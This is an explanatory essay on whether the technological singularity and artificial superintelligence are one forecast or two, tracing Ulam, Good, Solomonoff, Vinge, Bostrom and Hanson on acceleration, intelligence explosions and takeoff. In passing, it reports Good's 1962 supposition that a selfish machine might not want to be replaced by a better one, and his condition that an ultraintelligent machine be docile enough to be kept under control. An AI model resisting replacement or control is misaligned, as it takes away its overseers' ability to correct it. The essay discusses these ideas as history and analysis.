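# The technological singularity and artificial superintelligence: one forecast or two, and how their joining shaped the debate on AI risk

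## What do the two terms mean, and when are two predictions one forecast?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technological change becomes so rapid, or so foreign to human understanding, that human affairs can't continue in their familiar form. Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. To predict superintelligence is to predict a kind of mind rather than a change in the course of history. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that creating superhuman minds would cause the singularity, and many later writers have treated the two as a single event. Whether they are one event depends partly on facts about technology and partly on what people mean by the words.

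### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). It required an intellect far ahead of the most capable human minds in almost every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it would be conscious and what it would run on (a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue). Artificial superintelligence is the machine form. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual could do, but they are not intellects, and they fail at things any single brain can do, such as holding a conversation in real time. Without that exclusion, one could argue that superintelligence has existed for centuries, so its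 arrival would not be a forecast.

Human-level AI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, means a machine that can do about everything a human mind can do. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes such machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of problems. Authors and surveys define the exact threshold differently. A chess program that beats every living player is neither human-level AI nor a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

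An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which more capable systems design still more capable ones at a growing pace. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI risk, compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). In the strong version he describes, each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average of 0.9, the series dies out after a total of ten improvements, while with 1.1 it grows until some physical limit stops it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves AI software, AI that also improves chip technology, and AI that takes over chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less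 time than building a factory.

Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. It lasts days to months in a hard takeoff and years to decades in a soft one. The term describes how long the passage takes, whatever the mechanism. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that a hard takeoff does not require self-improvement, because ordinary work by human engineers might produce a large enough leap. Self-improvement can also start slowly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicts a slow takeoff but still considers an intelligence explosion very likely.

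### Three claims under one name

"Technological singularity" is an umbrella term for at least three predictions, which Bostrom separated in 1998.

The acceleration claim is that technological or economic change will become far faster than at any time in history. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the age of hunting and gathering, 909 years in the age of farming, and 6.3 years in the industrial age. Bostrom points out that one more jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. A more modest version is explosive growth, in which world output grows about ten times faster than in recent decades. Forecasters often set the threshold at 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years. A person could check either version from economic statistics without knowing who or what was doing the work.

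The superintelligence claim is that minds much more capable than human ones will exist. Bostrom made this claim in 1998, arguing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. The claim is about capability, so it would come true even if the machine stayed in a laboratory and the world economy kept growing at 3% a year.

The unpredictability claim is that beyond some point humans cannot know or understand what will happen. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at its level. Likewise, to know what a superhuman mind would do, a person would have to be at least as intelligent. Unlike the other claims, this one depends on who is predicting. In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) concluded that a singularity in this sense would not occur for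 him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however fast everything else was changing.

Unpredictability does not require superhuman minds. In 2006 Kay Hamacher derived a prediction horizon from a simple market model without intelligent machines, in which price and quantity adjust to each other round after round. For some shapes of the supply and demand curves, the sequence becomes chaotic and small errors about the starting point grow exponentially, so forecasts fail after a certain number of rounds.

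Yudkowsky sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other, but the strong ones tend to conflict, so people who hold several at once can contradict themselves. For example, a forecaster might extend today's curve of computing power smoothly past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. That forecast conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can say anything about 2099, and with the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that the curve would bend sharply upward once machines did the research.

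### Nine meanings of the word

The division into three claims is a simplification. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings from the literature. Each appears below beside the claim it is closest to.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change to match | Acceleration |
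| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Acceleration |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Superintelligence and acceleration together |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds come into being | Superintelligence |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Unpredictability |
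| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | None |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | None, though it begins with acceleration |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where it starts to slow | None |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Acceleration, at its extreme |

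Sandberg found three main groups of meanings for "singularity": accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The third is the hardest to classify because an intelligence explosion is both a route to superintelligence and a source of acceleration. Someone who has only this meaning in mind will naturally see the singularity and the arrival of superintelligence as a single event.

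Infinite progress corresponds to a finite-time singularity in mathematics, where a growth curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Few people, if any, think real progress could do this. Sandberg compares such points with the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. He regrets that the shared word has led some readers to dismiss every kind of technological singularity as unphysical.

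The inflexion point fits worst. On this meaning, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends, and it may already have passed. D. J. LePoire fitted S-shaped curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint in 1925, which would put the singularity of physics before the first electronic computers. Yudkowsky objected to the definition for a different reason, that it comes with no argument for why the inflexion point should matter. Phase transitions raise a similar problem about dates. If the shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry were phase transitions, as Hanson's growth record suggests, humanity has already lived through singularities without any change in the kind of mind involved. Other writers expect the next transition to join human beings into a global super-organism. It is unclear whether this would count as a superintelligence, since Bostrom excluded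 the scientific community on the grounds that it is not an intellect.

Even people who agree on a meaning may differ over scale and speed. Sandberg notes that a singularity might be local, with one entity or small group advancing far ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole economy changing together. It might unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

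### A test for one forecast or two

Two predictions are one forecast if each entails the other, or if the same observations would settle both. A strong correlation is not enough. Cold winters usually come with high heating bills, so anyone who expects a cold winter has a reason to expect a high bill. These are still two forecasts, because a mild winter with expensive gas would make only the second one true, and because we would check the first against temperature readings and the second against the bill. Entailment in one direction is not enough either. Snow entails cold, for example, but a winter can be cold without snow.

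Testing the prediction of superintelligence would require comparing a machine with the best human performers in each field, while testing the prediction of acceleration would require measuring output or the rate of invention. The two predictions might be settled decades apart. The unpredictability claim is harder to test, since a failed forecast shows that one forecaster failed but leaves open whether a better one could have succeeded.

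Entailment depends on which combinations are possible. Leaving unpredictability aside, there are four.

| | Change becomes far faster than ever before | Change does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence arrives** | Machines design better machines, each generation sooner than the last, and discoveries that might have taken a million years arrive within a century | Machine ability rises at a steady rate, passes the human level and keeps rising, while technology advances at its old pace |
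| **Superintelligence does not arrive** | Factories turn out human-level artificial workers on demand, and the economy doubles in months | Computer hardware levels off, no machine reaches the human level, and progress comes to an end |

Vinge's scenario includes both events, but he also described one with neither. He reasoned that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed in 1993, the hardware of the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, hardware performance would level off, and nothing would "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age.

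Superintelligence without acceleration corresponds to what Sandberg calls a linear takeover. He treats human intelligence as a constant, X, and machine intelligence as a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, which starts far below X, crosses it and keeps rising at the same rate. People are more sensitive to differences near their own level than to differences among much weaker minds, so Sandberg models *apparent* machine intelligence as e^(a+bt). Observers then see a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump, and may report an acceleration that has not happened. The scenario counts as superintelligence without acceleration only if machines that pass the human level do not speed up research themselves, a condition that believers in an intelligence explosion would dispute.

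Hanson's economic models describe acceleration without superintelligence. Human workers take about two decades to grow up, whereas a manufacturer can produce machine workers to meet demand. Sandberg reports Hanson's calculation that machines able to substitute for people would raise the growth rate at least tenfold. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. It would have a similar effect, and no copy would need to be more intelligent than the person it came from. But Vinge counted a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast as "weakly superhuman". On that view, an economy of fast emulations belongs in the cell with both acceleration and superintelligence, and the scenario is clearly acceleration alone only if the copies think at roughly human speed.

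If either mixed scenario is possible, the two claims do not entail each other. But a forecaster who gave the mixed scenarios one chance in a thousand could still treat the two predictions as one for most practical purposes, so whether they are one forecast depends mainly on how probable those scenarios are.

### What a definition can settle

Someone who asserts that a singularity requires superintelligence may be reporting a definition or making a claim about the world. Vinge was reporting a definition when he called superhumanity the essence of the singularity and wrote that without it "we would get a glut of technical riches". The legal scholar John Danaher did the same in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2012), which roughly defines the singularity as the point at which people create machines of greater-than-human intelligence. Given such a definition, the assertion is true by definition,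 like "bachelors are unmarried". An economy that doubled every month with only human-level workers would not be a counterexample, because a follower of Vinge would not call it a singularity.

If a singularity is defined as runaway change, the claim that it requires superintelligence is empirical. Bostrom describes how a person impressed by long-run growth curves might come to believe it, since it is hard to conceive of a world economy that doubles in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. That reasoning could be wrong. Hanson's human-level workers cast doubt on it, and an economy of such workers would refute the claim if it ever underwent runaway change.

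Many definitions mix the two terms. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses the word for an intelligence explosion, whether or not the process also speeds up without limit or diverges to infinity. His later reply to commentators describes it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* combines a radical break in history with AI as its trigger. On definitions like these, a singularity requires superintelligence by definition, but whether superintelligence would bring a singularity is an empirical question. Danaher's post separates the view that smarter-than-human AI will arrive from the further view that it will set off an explosion. If such AI arrived and no explosion followed, the singularity would have happened by Danaher's rough definition but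 not by Chalmers's.

Changing definitions in the middle of an argument can make a weak inference look sound. Someone might argue that the long rise of computing power shows a singularity is coming, define a singularity as the creation of superintelligence, and conclude that superintelligence is coming. The evidence supports at most a singularity in the sense of rapid change, but the definition uses the word to mean the creation of superhuman minds. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a separate argument that rapid change produces such minds. A critic makes the same mistake in reverse by showing that exponential curves always flatten eventually and taking this to refute the forecast of superintelligence. A machine on Sandberg's straight line could reach superintelligence without exponential growth.

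## How did Good and Vinge tie accelerating technology to machine intelligence?

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge named two precursors for his forecast. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked about accelerating technology before his death in 1957, and I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better ones. Von Neumann's recorded remark does not mention a superhuman mind, and Good did not call what he foresaw a singularity.

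### A singularity without superhuman minds

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann's friend for 25 years, recalled one of their conversations in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). They had discussed the ever-faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that this progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their known form. He gave the conversation a single sentence, at the end of a paragraph about von Neumann's fear that people might come to value abstract science less. He did not say when the conversation took place, what drove the acceleration, or which of them chose the phrase "essential singularity".

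In the theory of complex functions, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. On the next page Ulam described von Neumann's forecasts of political events as "a sort of analytic continuation" from his knowledge of ancient history. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, but it cannot extend the function to an essential singularity. The metaphor may therefore have been about the limits of forecasting as well as the speed of change, though Ulam did not say so.

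Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam described the work von Neumann did late in life on computing machines, the nervous system and a theory of automata, which von Neumann did not live to finish. That work could have supported a different argument, but Ulam did not connect any of it with the singularity. The remark as we have it is only about accelerating technology and the break in human affairs that would result.

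### Good's argument from machine design

Good worked on his argument for several years before he published its famous version. In a 1959 report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

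In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then probably be possible at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, which he defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is close to the acceleration claim, though limited to science, so Good had tied acceleration to machine intelligence about twenty years before Vinge published his first piece on the singularity.

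Good (1965) condensed the five-step reasoning into a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and later writers quote this version.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
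4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough.

The third step nearly follows from the first two. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. The small gap is that Good compared the machine with any one person, but a large community of researchers would probably have built it. A machine might outdo every individual engineer and still need a long time to outdo all of them together.

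The fourth step requires much more than the third. We can infer at least one improvement, and perhaps an endless series, from "it could design a better machine", but even an endless series need not be an explosion. If the second machine is 50% more capable than the first, the third 25% more capable than the second, and the percentage gain keeps halving, every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever 2.4 times as capable as the first. If each machine is instead 10% more capable than the one before but takes twice as long to design, capability grows without limit but ever more slowly. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise about the size of the improvements and the time between them, but he wrote only "unquestionably". He also needed to assume that the machine would actually do the design work.

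Good had considered some of these difficulties in 1962. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, computers would still be "fantastically useful" for finding information, translating and composing music, but most of their work would seem uninspired beside that of gifted people. The main hope of an explosive development would then be breeding people for genius.

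The fifth step requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition qualifies only the claim that people need invent nothing more. By Good's reasoning, a disobedient machine would set off an explosion just as surely as an obedient one. Readers who meet the passage second-hand can miss the condition, because Sandberg ended his quotation just before it and the copy in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits it too.

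In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. That forecast failed too, but we can infer little about his argument from the missed dates, because nobody has yet had such a machine to test the fourth step.

Good also came close to the unpredictability claim. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but such machines would design all the later ones, and he doubted he could guess what principles they would devise. He added that society would change "in an unimaginable way". Sandberg sees a common theme in Good's argument and Ulam's sentence, that accelerating technology quickly brings people to a state that challenges the human condition. Both do describe that outcome, but Ulam's sentence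 attributes it to technological progress in general, while Good's argument depends on the invention of an ultraintelligent machine.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Good published no equations for his intelligence explosion. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on inductive reasoning in machines, wrote some twenty years later in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The paper lists the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting as milestone A in the history of AI, followed by six more milestones.

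| Milestone | What it is | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C and D | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
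| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years more |

The calculation covers the last stage. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community alone equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also equal to 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on the machines. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff assumed that

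dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In words, the community grows as fast as money can buy new capacity, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. In 1985 the price was halving about every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would halve the price every two years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

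Growth here depends on c², so once c is large, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If growth were proportional to c, the community would grow exponentially but remain finite at every date. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Spending matters surprisingly little, since a hundredth of the money makes the time to the infinity point less than five times as long.

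In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the community, would cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall by a factor of about a thousand in forty years, to 100 million. Spending ten million dollars a year would then make R equal to 0.1, which gives about 11 years to the infinity point. The process would therefore start in 2025 and reach infinity in about 2036. Solomonoff warned that his estimate for the cost of a brain might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. He also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, so the errors might roughly cancel.

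Solomonoff did not expect growth to reach infinity, because infinities of this kind, he wrote, usually show that the equations stop being valid somewhere before that point. The weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its cost had fallen only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted that believing in undiscovered successors was a matter of faith. He forecast growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years. He compared the effect to relativity, automobiles, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year.

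The equations also assume that twice as many computer scientists make progress twice as fast, with no delay for building factories or running experiments. Sandberg points out that the equations describe one technical community, not the growth of technology in general.

The infinity point in Solomonoff's equations comes from cheap copying and a feedback on price, and doesn't require a machine more intelligent than a person. The quantity c can grow because people build more copies of a milestone E machine, which has near-human ability in a few fields. Solomonoff did expect much more intelligent machines, and thought that a single large machine would outperform many separate ones of the same total capacity because its parts could communicate so well. He rejected the idea that people would be unable to understand the period. He thought very intelligent machines could explain new technologies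 to people and predict the results of social policies better than anyone could before.

### How Vinge joined the two lines

By then Vinge had named the singularity. In a 2001 recollection reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that things would be very different soon after people created a human-equivalent intelligence. The creative impetus would no longer come from humans, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. He looked for precursors only later, when he wrote the 1993 essay, so he seems to have reached the idea without von Neumann's remark, although both used the word "singularity".

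The idea first appeared in print in January 1983, in a short piece Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". As evidence, he said that he and his fellow science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

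The *Omni* passage joins the superintelligence claim to the unpredictability claim. Acceleration is only a background reason why a writer would need a war to hold progress back. In 1993 Vinge opened with the acceleration of technology, which he considered the main feature of the twentieth century, and expected it to lead to a change as large as the first appearance of human beings. He wrote that this change would happen because people would soon use technology to create minds more intelligent than their own.

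Vinge's reasoning involves acceleration both before and after superhuman intelligence. Beforehand, ordinary technological progress, above all the steady improvement of computer hardware, provides the means of creating superhuman minds. Those minds then drive progress much faster and create still more intelligent minds in still less time. This second stage is Good's intelligence explosion, and Vinge quoted Good for it. The first stage resembles what von Neumann had talked about, and Vinge thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind.

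The two lines thus became one forecast, but its two halves rest on different evidence. Vinge could point to decades of hardware data to support the first half, that computers would improve until someone built a superhuman mind. For the second half, that runaway progress would follow, he had Good's argument and an analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can work, he wrote, but human beings run "what-if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a similar change. The analogy makes a large jump in speed easier to imagine, but the hardware data cannot confirm it, because computers could follow their trend until someone builds a superhuman mind and runaway progress might still not follow.

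An Elon University profile quotes Vinge as saying that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, it would be "only a small leap" to imagine smarter ones soon afterwards. His 1993 forecast had no equations, and Sandberg notes that its mathematical form depends on details Vinge left open. His words fit both a finite-time singularity and acceleration that never reaches infinity. If each doubling of technology takes half as long as the last (four years, then two, then one), infinitely many doublings fit into eight years, and technology reaches infinity by the end of them. But if the doublings take four years, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, their total length has no limit, so technology keeps accelerating without reaching infinity at any date.

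### Four routes, of which one is AI

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence.

- Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
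- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first route requires a stand-alone artificial superintelligence. The second and third produce a superhuman combination of people and machines, and the fourth improves the human brain, much as Good's fallback of breeding geniuses would have. So even for Vinge, who considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity, artificial superintelligence was one of several sufficient causes. If another route succeeded first, a singularity by his definition would begin, perhaps without any artificial superintelligence.

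Vinge also took the routes other than AI seriously. He called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and considered it very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human case. He claimed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. He proposed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software that would let a group think better than its members, and direct links to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. His outline *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) still lists AI alongside the internet, networks of small distributed devices, better interfaces and bioscience.

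### The thirty-year prediction

The first three routes depend on hardware, and Vinge took his date from the hardware trend. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030.

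Vinge conceded that hardware might not be enough. Developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines might have to wait until computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. This makes it harder to predict a date from hardware trends, since they do not show how long the software will take.

Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, the first sign would be the levelling-off of computer hardware performance in his golden-age scenario, which he expected to begin in the early 2000s. That has not happened. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept raising total performance by running many processors in parallel. If a singularity was coming, Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs, true technological unemployment to finally arrive, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster.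 Those signs would fit any rapid technological change, whether or not it led to superhuman minds.

The thirty-year period that began with the talk ended in March 2023. Nobody had created an intelligence that clearly exceeded human intelligence across the board by then, and nobody has by October 2026, so the thirty-year prediction has failed. The abstract of the symposium version, at the head of the copy titled *The Singularity*, contains a weaker claim, that within thirty years people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. This claim is harder to judge because, if someone later builds such a mind and finds that it runs on the computers of 2023, the abstract will have been right about the hardware.

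The window Vinge gave in fixed dates stays open until the end of 2030. If it closes without a superhuman intelligence, that will be weaker evidence against him than it seems, because he said only that he would be surprised. The outcome is also hard to judge because Vinge included routes through networks and interfaces but set no threshold at which a person with a computer, or a network with its users, becomes superhuman. An admirer could count a team of people and machines as a success, while a critic could regard them as people with good tools. A missed date also wouldn't disprove the causal claim, since a superhuman mind created in 2045 could still speed up progress as Vinge and Good expected.

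## Did Vinge and his first critics see one claim or several?

In 1998 Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's forecast examined more closely than it had been. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment, among them I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. None of those four sent a comment, but thirteen others did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to them all. From 6 to 20 September, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wished to join argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints eight of the comments.

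Hanson limited the topic to Vinge's version because, he told the list, he wanted to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". He had little success. The list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include a biblical parody by Yudkowsky, in which the singularity appears to each observer in the terms of his own profession. Vinge the mathematician sees models break down, Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson the economist sees one more revolution at a rapid but knowable pace.

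### Bostrom's question

Bostrom observed that different authors, and sometimes the same author at different times, used "the singularity" to mean at least three distinct things. He called them Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, and they correspond to the acceleration, superintelligence and unpredictability claims. His Unpredictability is a point "beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. His Superintelligence covers only machines, so if biologists made the human brain superhuman, that would bring a singularity by Vinge's definition but would not make Bostrom's claim true.

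Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition of "singularity". If Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, that would mean either that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, though worth settling so that people would not talk past one another. It also affects how we score the forecast, because if all three claims belong to the definition, the failure of any one means that no singularity occurred.

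Vinge answered the question for Verticality when he called it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He supported it with his 1993 analogy between natural selection, human thought and faster simulation. If Verticality is a side effect, it is not part of the definition of a singularity, so a superhuman mind that changed the world slowly would still bring one. A post of 16 September fits this reading, because in it Vinge divided the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity, which makes a soft takeoff one kind of singularity. He also reduced his position to two points.

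1. People could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technology keeps advancing for "another few years".
2. Once such minds existed, progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than it had been before.

Neither point is about how fast change would be. The claim about understanding is much weaker than Bostrom's Unpredictability, because progress can become harder to understand and still allow useful predictions. So Vinge was committed to Superintelligence and a mild form of Unpredictability, and Verticality was a further guess.

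Vinge still left part of Bostrom's question open, since he did not say whether a loss of understanding defines the singularity or merely accompanies it. In 1993 he had called the creation of superhuman minds the "precise cause" of the coming change, which suggests that the singularity is the change rather than the creation of those minds. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* suggests the opposite, because it identifies the singularity with the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

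Hanson gave up when he read the two points. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept. For Hanson, timing had been the main issue. On 7 September he had written that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman AI, and a world we can hardly envision, as possibilities for the next billion years. Vinge's view was radical because he expected the machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Without the timing, few people would dispute the claim. Hanson overstated this a little, since "another few years" is a claim about dates, but he was right that the summary leaves out how quickly change would follow.

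### Nanotechnology without superintelligence

Bostrom's comment also includes a test case that separates the claims. He considered superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important future technologies. By nanotechnology he meant mature molecular manufacturing, including an assembler that could build almost anything. He expected either technology to lead to the other fairly soon. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and assemblers should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. Researchers could then use neural networks or genetic algorithms to develop intelligent software, perhaps within a few years, or upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed.

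If the software proved very hard and uploading did not work, the world would have nanotechnology without superintelligence, at least for a time. Bostrom thought progress would then be very fast by 1998 standards, but there would be no singularity. Complex machines and medical instruments would still be extremely hard to design, and manufacturers would presumably need several years before they made most things by nanotechnology. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still lead to a singularity. Nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include experience and thought.

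Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not bring a singularity, but the two gave different accounts of what would happen. Vinge expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off, as in his golden-age scenario. Bostrom had predicted very fast progress and did not mention a plateau.

We can test whether the verdict is an argument or follows from the definition by changing the facts of the case. Suppose human engineers with ordinary software solve the design problems easily, and assemblers double world output every month. By Vinge's definition there is still no singularity, regardless of how difficult the design problems are. But Bostrom judged the case by the pace of change, so he would no longer have a reason to deny a singularity. His verdict was therefore an argument, based on the empirical premise that people without superhuman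 help could not solve the design problems fast enough.

That argument depends on a threshold for speed. If most of the world's manufacturing switched to new methods within several years, that would be faster than any industrial change so far (electrification took decades). Bostrom must have meant Verticality to require an even faster change, but his phrase for the required speed, "extremely great", is too vague to set a threshold.

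The test case might also be short-lived, because an economy with assemblers would have the hardware to run uploads at high speed. These minds would be only weakly superhuman, but Vinge wrote on the list that to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist". Nanotechnology is therefore a clean test only while attempts at both AI and uploading fail.

### Would smarter minds raise the growth rate?

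Hanson attacked the supposed side effect, taking Vinge to claim that smarter entities produce even smarter entities faster. He noted that some people imagine this as an engineer who repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes about 1% less time than the last. If the first round takes a month, the engineer completes infinitely many rounds in 101 months, or just under eight and a half years, and its intelligence becomes infinite.

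The explosion disappears if the task gets harder as the engineer improves. If each round is 1% harder than the last, every round takes a month and intelligence grows by about 13% a year. If each is 2% harder, the rounds take longer and longer.

Hanson thought that such tasks usually do get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first (later models treat this as diminishing returns). Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly over time. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers effectively smarter for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip.

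Hanson also objected that he expected a one-time gain in intelligence to bring a one-time jump in output, with no lasting rise in the growth rate. He found little support in the economic literature for a simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speed. If an advance in intelligence made everyone 50% more productive in an economy growing at 3% a year, output would jump by 50% and then continue to grow at 3% a year from the higher level. He granted that growth rates may increase with the size of the world economy, but that process would have been going on for millennia, so it gives no reason to expect more acceleration than the historical trend already suggests.

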